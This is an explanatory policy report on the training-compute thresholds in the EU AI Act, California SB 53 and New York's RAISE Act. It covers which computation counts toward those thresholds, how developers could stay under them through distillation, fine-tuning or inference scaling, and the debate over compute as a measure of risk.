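The FCC had to decide which minutes belonged in a carrier's ratio before it could use the ratio to catch anyone, and it was still refining the answer in 2023. Lawmakers who regulate AI models by training compute must likewise specify which computation counts toward a threshold such as 10^26 operations, because a developer rarely builds a model in a single run. It may generate some of its own training data, train helper models, abandon runs that go badly and keep adjusting the model after release.

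### The numbers

The EU draws its main line at 10^25 operations, while California and New York draw theirs ten times as high, at 10^26.

| Rule | Number of operations | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The Act presumes systemic risk, which brings stricter duties | Law |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | More than 10^23, if the model generates language or turns text into images or video | The model probably counts as a general-purpose AI model | Non-binding guidance |
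| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The model is a "frontier model" | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | The model is a "frontier model" | Law, in force from January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | The model would have been a "covered model" | Vetoed in 2024 |
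| Draft federal bill by Anthropic | More than 10^25 | The model would be a frontier model | Leaked draft |

The AI Act gives no compute figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied one. The Act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It had first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest runs in its sample, by universities and non-profit groups, did not represent the models it wanted to regulate.

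A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below 10^23, while another has only 600 million and lies above it, because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

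In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden described the models of concern by their dangerous capabilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, he also told the Commerce Department to write precise technical conditions for reporting, and the order's two compute thresholds applied only until it did. President Trump revoked the order before the department finished its rule.

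New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act applied only to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million. The amended version adopted California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with New York's and California's as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

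Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced SAFE without a compute figure, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three bills without mentioning one. But SAFE would let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, require developers to set and keep to limits on the inputs they use to build frontier models. Compute is the most obvious such input, so CAISI could introduce a compute limit even if Congress wrote none into the bill.

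The 10^25 figure in the table's last row comes from a draft bill by the AI company Anthropic that circulated in Congress in October 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic then promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

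### What developers have to add up

Most training compute usually goes into pretraining, a long run over a broad body of data that gives the model its general abilities. The developer then fine-tunes the model on narrower data and may use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well it scores on tasks. The developer may also use an existing model to write training material, called synthetic data.

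The AI Act's preamble covers computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then worked through the harder cases. A developer must count:

- The compute spent generating synthetic data that it keeps private, including samples it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100.
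- The compute behind any existing weights (another word for parameters) that it builds into the model. If it merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations, the result starts at 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU's line.

It may leave out:

- Synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.
- Safety tests and other evaluations.
- Experiments that helped only by teaching its staff something, including failed attempts at generating data.
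- The training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and of other auxiliary models.
- The training of the stronger model in distillation.
- Calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

Under these rules, an abandoned training run counts if the developer reuses its weights in the final model, but not if the developer uses only what it learned from the run. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed to generate all 100 to find the best 10. The same reasoning would support counting failed experiments, since a developer may need several failed runs to find a training method that works. The Commission probably left them out for practical reasons, because a laboratory's experiments often inform several models and nobody could divide them precisely among those models.

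The Commission also uses two different totals. For the 10^25 threshold, developers add up the cumulative compute just described. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission's indicator that a model is general-purpose, they count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which on a natural reading excludes generating synthetic data. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^22 operations to train a small model and another 4 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data for it. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23, but on that reading only 8 × 10^22 counts toward the 10^23 threshold, so the model falls below it.

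A model's cumulative compute can keep growing after release, because the Commission treats the developer's later work on it as part of the same model and tells developers to track compute throughout the model's life. A model released at 9 × 10^24 could cross the threshold through a year of further reinforcement learning. The developer could dispute this, because the Act's preamble refers to activities "prior to deployment".

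The American definitions are much shorter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts compute for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's rule in nearly the same words. Neither definition mentions synthetic data, merged weights, abandoned runs, reward models or safety tests. New York's definitions also do not explain when a modification becomes material.

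The states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. This difference would matter to a developer that did much of its training in integer arithmetic. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, regardless of its precision.

### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide text. For some large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

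C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Here C is 6 × 10^12 × 1.2 × 10^13, or 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The table adds invented figures for the developer's other work, all in units of 10^25 operations.

| Work | Compute used | Counted under the EU guidelines | Counted under SB 53, narrow reading | Counted under SB 53, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
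| Pretraining | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Generating private synthetic data for pretraining | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| An abandoned run whose weights the developer did not reuse | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety testing | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

On the narrow reading of SB 53, generating data is preparation for the "original training run" and not part of it. The total is then 8.8 × 10^25 operations, so the model is not a frontier model in California. On the broad reading, generating the data is part of training, so the total is 1.08 × 10^26 operations and the model is covered. The developer can cite the word "run" in support of the narrow reading. A regulator can answer that the total only has to "include" the listed items, which leaves room for others.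 New York's wording raises the same question.

The EU's presumption applies to this model however its compute is counted, since pretraining alone is seven times the threshold. The counting rule matters more for a model one-tenth the size. That model's total is 1.08 × 10^25 with the synthetic data and 8.8 × 10^24 without it, so the presumption applies only because the EU counts synthetic data. If the developer discarded three-quarters of the data it generated and counted only what it kept, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

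Developers can only estimate these totals. The Commission asks for an estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, differs from the actual compute by no more than 30 percent of the estimate. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. That margin is larger than the difference the synthetic data made in the example.

Developers may also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's examples assume a share of 50 percent, at which 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 34 days for the pretraining run above. If the developer assumed 35 percent, the estimate for the same chips and days would fall from 7.2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. The Commission expects developers to document such assumptions. The California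 and New York definitions do not specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

### Presumption or fixed line

The AI Act does best on the presumption test. Its legal category is models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, using benchmark results, forecasts and details of how it built the model. The developer bears the burden of proof and has to meet the stricter duties while the Commission considers its argument. It cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

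That standard rises as the best models improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25 unless the Commission changes it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. As the frontier moves further beyond 10^25, more developers just above the threshold can truthfully say that their models are not among the most advanced. The drafters provided for exceptions, but the Commission may have to decide many of these cases.

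Under the Act, the Commission may also put a model below the compute threshold in the stricter class by designation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. In principle, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to that class even before the Commission designates it. But for a model that a developer trains from scratch, only crossing the threshold currently creates a duty to notify the Commission. A developer that matched the best models with 9 × 10^24 operations would be subject to the stricter duties without having to tell the Commission that the model existed.

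The Commission would then have to find the model itself, and it may not be trying hard to do so. In February 2026 it gave low priority to further work on the designation criteria, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. It can still designate models under the criteria already in the Act. The FCC's 3:1 presumption for dial-up traffic could also be challenged in both directions, but a carrier with money at stake could bring that challenge, whereas here the Commission has to act.

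California and New York use fixed definitions and so fail the presumption test. A general-purpose model above 10^26 is a frontier model even if its developer can prove that it is harmless, and a model at 9.9 × 10^25 is not one whatever it can do. With a fixed line, developers know in advance whether the law applies, and the state does not have to judge each model. Fixed lines also make sense where the duties are mostly to publish and report, because covering a harmless model by mistake puts little burden on its developer. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risk and might then require new legislation.

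California had considered a more flexible rule. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and instead required that a model both use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. They also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

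The FCC did the reverse in 2019, when it added a ratio that covered carriers without a revenue-sharing agreement. The cost floor would also have raised the effective threshold as computing became cheaper. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell to $50 million, a developer could have used 2 × 10^26 before the bill applied.

### Function and the missing biological threshold

The Commission's 10^23 figure does well on the function test because it is only an indicator. A speech transcription model may exceed it, but the Commission would not treat the model as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the figure still counts as general-purpose in the exceptional case that it can perform a wide range of tasks competently. A developer therefore gains little by keeping a broadly capable model slightly under 10^23, provided the Commission notices the model.

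The state definitions also include functional criteria, but only to narrow the category. A frontier model must be trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations, be designed for general output and be adaptable to many tasks. The law does not cover a model that fails any of these conditions.

Specialised biological models are the clearest gap. Biden's order set a threshold for them a thousand times lower than its general one, but neither California nor New York adopted the lower threshold. Both states' definitions cover only models trained on a broad data set, so a model trained only on genetic sequences would fall outside them however much compute its developer used. The EU's general-purpose class would normally exclude it too.

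## Getting the same capability from fewer counted operations

A developer can count its operations exactly as a rule requires and still stay below the threshold by choosing methods that get more capability from each counted operation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four such methods and proposes a rule change for each. It was written while Biden's executive order was in force, so its American proposals refer to that order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

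| Method | What it can save, by their estimate | Change they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | No figure; extra training worth about 14 percent of the original run brings a measurable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Reusing an existing model as a teacher | Up to about nine-tenths of the training compute | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or divide the threshold by ten |
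| Expanding a smaller model | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the threshold to between a fifth and a half of its normal level |
| Computing more for each answer | About 99 percent, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times as much inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total |

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer has a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and wants a better one. A new run of 1.2 × 10^26 would cross the American threshold of 10^26. If the rule counts only the original run, the developer can instead train its existing model with another 4 × 10^25 operations and stay under the threshold. The executive order left this possibility open. The EU, California and New York have closed this version of the gap by counting a developer's own fine-tuning.

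Pistillo and Villalobos did not want every operation to count. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, and Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. So they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. In the scaling law they used, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2 percent fall in loss, the smallest they could distinguish from noise, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute. They rounded this 14.4 percent increase up to 15 percent.

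That exemption would create a second threshold to stay under. A developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 could add 14 percent and reach 1.026 × 10^26 without counting any of the addition. The scaling law also describes pretraining, and some later stages of training now improve capability far more per operation. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used "reasoning" model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores across OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much, although reasoning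 training had probably added less than 20 percent to the real total.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It found almost no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and data from Anthropic's Claude models suggested that roughly half of the improvement came from longer thinking at inference, not from the training. Even so, the effect on a compute threshold is large. In a later illustration, Epoch AI compared two developers whose models perform equally well. One spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, while the other uses the new methods and spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The second developer's post-training is 10 percent of its pretraining, so it would not count under the 15 percent rule. Counting it in full, as the EU does, raises the total only from $20 million to $22 million worth of compute.

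In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training totals within perhaps a year.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos group it with two similar techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, an already trained system guides a new one. In one experiment, the new system needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match a system trained from scratch. In reincarnation, a developer reuses earlier training to speed up a new run. Researchers reported savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the old system and 2 to 5 times for surpassing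 it.

Their tenfold figure for all three is probably too high for a model with broad abilities. Some of their evidence measures how much smaller the student is, and smaller students are often weaker. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that distillation could cut compute severalfold across a wide range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. It also collected scores for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token.

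| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model with a fifth of the teacher's active parameters nearly matched the teacher on MATH but scored 22 to 24 points lower on the other two tests, so MATH alone would overstate how much of the teacher's ability it kept.

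Existing rules do little to cover distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The EU's compute count leaves out the teacher's training. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A developer could therefore train a teacher above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only a student that falls below it. Pistillo and Villalobos call the hidden teacher an "incognito" model. A rule covers such a model only if its duties begin before release.

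A rule that covered every student of a covered teacher would close the gap, but it would also cover models like the smallest one in the table, which solved fewer than a third of the competition problems. Limiting the rule to students that nearly match their teachers' capabilities would require capability tests, which compute thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary for most models. If another company owns the teacher, the student's developer may also not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

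### Expanding a smaller model

A developer can also add untrained parameters to a trained model and train the enlarged version, which learns faster because part of it already works. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, training the small model took 1 percent of the total compute, and after about half the usual training the expanded model matched an ordinary one.

If a method saves a share s of the compute, a developer can stay at the threshold T and reach a capability that would otherwise take T / (1 − s) operations. At the EU's threshold, savings of 20 to 76 percent would give the capability of a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25 operations. This matters only to developers already near the threshold. The estimates come from models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, so the saving in a frontier run could be quite different.

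The EU counts the compute behind any weights a developer reuses, so splitting the work into two stages, each below the threshold, doesn't avoid the rule. California and New York refer to "the original training run," which makes it less clear whether training the small model in the first stage counts. If that stage is only 1 percent of the total, counting it makes little difference. No rule adjusts for the compute the method saves.

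### Computing more for each answer

A developer can leave training unchanged and use more compute when the model answers questions, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best, or by letting the model reason for longer. In one mathematics test cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, sampling ten times as many answers improved results as much as using five times the training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured how much extra inference makes up for less training compute in newer models. He did the work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a stake in whether compute thresholds work because it has proposed an international agreement built on them. He found that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). The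 ratio in his own example is about 14, which is more favourable to the developer. In that example, a model trained with 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the science score that a model trained with 10^25 operations reached with 111,300.

The exchange also has a limit. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. He compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific coding test, though the smaller one gained more on some other tests. These results make it unlikely that a developer could use inference alone to make a 10^24 model equal to a 10^27 one, a possibility that worried the philosopher Toby Ord.

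No compute threshold in force counts inference, as *Beyond Training* points out. Pistillo and Villalobos consider a model trained with 10^24 operations that would normally use about 10^11 for a request. If the developer raises that to 10^15, Pistillo and Villalobos would multiply the training total by 100, which puts the model at 10^26 and above the EU's line. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) This conversion is hard to apply because users can change the amount of inference. A customer can ask for more reasoning, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it as long as they like, so the same weights would be above the line for one user and below it for another.

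Relying on heavy inference also raises a developer's costs with every request, whereas access stimulation earned rural carriers more money with every call. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the added cost could make the method unattractive.

Ord also described how a laboratory can have a model think for a long time to write better training data for its successor, which may need no more pretraining than the first model did. The EU counts the operations spent generating such data if the developer keeps it private.

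### How far capability and compute have separated

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it at tasks such as coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1, which R1 rivalled on some tests, took 4 × 10^25. If both figures are right, two comparable models fell on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

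The compute needed to match an existing capability also falls every year as methods improve. An older estimate was a decline of about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training, and estimated a decline of 16 to 60 times a year. At the older rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about two years later. At the newer rates, the same drop would take seven to ten months.

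Leading developers still appear to be scaling up. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A commentator's estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* put the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10^27, or 13 times the American threshold and 130 times the EU's.

### Whether anyone has done this to avoid a rule

Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do, and Epoch AI's studies cover what developers have done, but neither documents a case of a developer using one of these methods to escape a reporting threshold. Yew and colleagues looked for avoidance of the AI Act and found little evidence of any kind of avoidance.

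GPT-5 is a weak example of avoiding a threshold, because no American rule at 10^26 was in force when it was released in August 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, and California did not enact SB 53 until September. Epoch AI gives commercial reasons for GPT-5 using less training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training brought better returns, OpenAI had not yet worked out how to apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and rivals were pressing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

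The best-documented dispute concerns distillation. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected output from over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop quoted them as saying that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

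China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports one such case, in which Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, began fine-tuning its own model on data generated by a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had released that model openly, so the example does not rebut the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

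Some researchers doubt that distillation contributes as much as the agencies say. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that it mainly supplies examples for the early stage of post-training, and that the developer must then do a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning itself. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that the real gains come from reinforcement learning. His company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs, so he knows the practice firsthand and has an interest in its reputation. He says developers do this because paying human experts to write the same material is slower and far more expensive.

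CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says Chinese developers have another motive, a shortage of advanced chips caused by US export controls. Anthropic, which sells access to the models concerned, gives the same account. If they are right, these companies did use distillation to get around a compute rule, but one that limited which chips they could buy rather than what they had to report.

There is no documented case of a developer reducing its counted operations to stay below a threshold, but this is weak evidence that nobody has done so, because developers seldom publish their compute totals. A cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations would be suspicious, but outside estimates are too rough to show one.

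### What staying under the line is worth

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, which implies about $10 million at 10^25, the EU's threshold. Yew and colleagues cite compliance estimates of up to €400,000 per system or model, or up to 17 percent of development costs. Treating a euro as a dollar, €400,000 is 4 percent of the $10 million training cost, and 17 percent of that cost is $1.7 million. These estimates may not reflect what a leading developer spends on testing and securing a model with systemic risk.

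Suppose a developer wants the performance of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. It can train that model for $20 million and comply with the stricter EU duties, or spend $10 million on a model just under 10^25 and make up the difference with more inference. By Ruiloba Portilla's rate, halving the training compute multiplies the inference needed, and so the inference bill, by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. The smaller model is therefore cheaper overall only if the larger model's inference bill would have been low.

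| Compliance cost avoided | The smaller model is cheaper if the original inference bill is below |
|---|---|
| None | $6.1 million |
| $0.4 million | $6.3 million |
| $3.4 million (17 percent of $20 million) | $8.2 million |

The first row applies even without a rule, because the developer saves $10 million on training. The rule therefore changes the decision only for a developer whose inference bill is between $6.1 million and, at most, $8.2 million. A developer with a popular product would spend far more than that on inference, so it would train the larger model. A run as large as Grok 4's would have to shrink by a factor of 50 to fall below the EU's threshold, which is more than distillation or expansion could plausibly make up.

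Distillation saves training compute without raising the cost of each answer, so a small developer near the threshold would often choose it even without the rule, and could end up below it without considering the rule at all. That would make a backstop like the FCC's hard to use. The FCC could show that Wide Voice had restructured in order to collect charges, whereas a developer that distils a model has an obvious commercial reason unrelated to the rule.

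The calculation leaves out delay. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI passed up a larger model in 2025 partly because it would have taken too long. A rule that made developers wait for approval would give them a stronger reason to stay under the threshold than a rule that required only a report.

### The argument over compute as a measure

Critics say compute thresholds err in both directions. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that harmless models will incur the cost of audits and reports while capable models built by distillation escape them. When Biden's order set the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025),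 in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, ask the EU's AI Office to reconsider compute as a proxy for risk. Their project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Defenders reply that if the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, the developer of a harmless model above it faces only a notification requirement and some evaluations. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, adds that somebody has to decide which models to test, since testing every new model would burden start-ups most. Other measures, such as the number of users, become available only after release, which is too late to prevent harm.

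That answers the complaint about harmless models better than the complaint about dangerous ones. Later tests can clear a model that the threshold caught by mistake, but nobody runs them on a model that it missed. Transformer accepts that a filter will miss some dangerous models, and suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or also covering models whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold. It calls the last idea "a bit of a fudge". California dropped a clause of that kind from SB 1047. Maldonado would go further by having CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She does not explain how a developer would know before training whether its model will meet the definition. Knowing this in advance is the main advantage of counting compute.

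Much of the disagreement comes from judging thresholds by two different purposes. Ruiloba Portilla's results support using thresholds to find the models where a new capability is likely to appear first, since the most heavily trained models still score highest at any level of inference. Transformer argued for thresholds only for that purpose. Thresholds are much worse at finding every model that has a given capability, because the compute needed to reach that capability falls so quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months.

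The two purposes also require moving the threshold in opposite directions. A regulator looking for new capabilities would raise it as the frontier advances, which would also solve the problem of Maldonado's 200 models. A regulator that wanted to keep covering every model with a particular dangerous capability would have to lower it, at MIRI's rates by a factor of ten in less than a year.

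## Which models and which companies are covered

A developer could restart its compute count if it persuaded a regulator that its latest training had produced a new model. It could avoid the count entirely if the law treated another company as the developer. California and New York also base their heavier duties on the company's revenue.

### When a model becomes a new one

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of its large pretraining run. Any later work on the model by the developer, or by another firm on its behalf, counts as development of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. Orrick notes that this includes fine-tuning for a special purpose. A developer therefore cannot reset the compute total by renaming an update or hiring a contractor to make it.

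The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur a model's boundaries, and responds by reading the word "model" broadly. But its counting rules leave the compute used to train the teacher model out of the student's total. If a developer distils a small model from its own large one, the guidelines do not settle whether the small model is a later stage of the large one, with the same duties, or a separate model with a low total. The developer would have fewer duties under the second reading.

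*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase. Instead, large frontier developers must write and publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial. They must follow the framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can choose a lenient criterion at the outset, but it cannot quietly loosen it before a particular release. Smaller frontier developers need not write a framework, so they must report substantial modifications without any published criterion. New York uses the same wording.

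### The one-third test

Many companies adapt models they did not train. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a company modifies a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It can use up to 10^25 operations without becoming a provider. If it uses 1.2 × 10^25, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the original model had systemic risk, and must notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties. If the original had no systemic risk, the company's documentation would only have to cover the modification and the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers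 who become providers as exceptional.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The relative threshold is very high for the largest models. A third of 1.3 × 10^27, the estimated compute of the biggest 2026 models, is about 4.3 × 10^26, nearly as much as xAI used to train Grok 4. Few outsiders could fine-tune these models up to that threshold today, since developers rarely release the weights of their largest models.

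The guidelines do not explain how to treat several modifications in a row. Suppose a model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of which is 2 × 10^24, and a company fine-tunes it four times, using 1.5 × 10^24 operations each time. The table shows three ways to measure each round.

| Round | Total compute after the round | This round as a share of the original | All rounds so far as a share of the original | This round as a share of the version it started from |
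|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 25% | 75% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 25% | 100% | 14% |

Only the cumulative measure makes the company a provider, which happens in the second round. That measure fits best with how the Commission adds up a developer's own later work. But it would not help if four unrelated companies each did one round. None of them would use more than a third, and the model would pass 10^25 operations in the third round, yet none of them would clearly have to notify the Commission.

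Modifiers can also change a model's capabilities a great deal with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to its training compute, so a company that did the same to someone else's model would use well under a third of the original training compute. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who advise or run businesses that build on AI models, raise this objection in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. They add that modifiers may not know how much compute the original developer used.

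The Commission addresses the second problem by lowering the line to a third of the relevant legal threshold when a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute. The line for the model in the first example is then 3.3 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^25, and the line for the 6 × 10^24 model is 3.3 × 10^22 instead of 2 × 10^24, about 60 times lower. A modifier therefore almost never benefits from not knowing the original compute, though a generous estimate of it would help.

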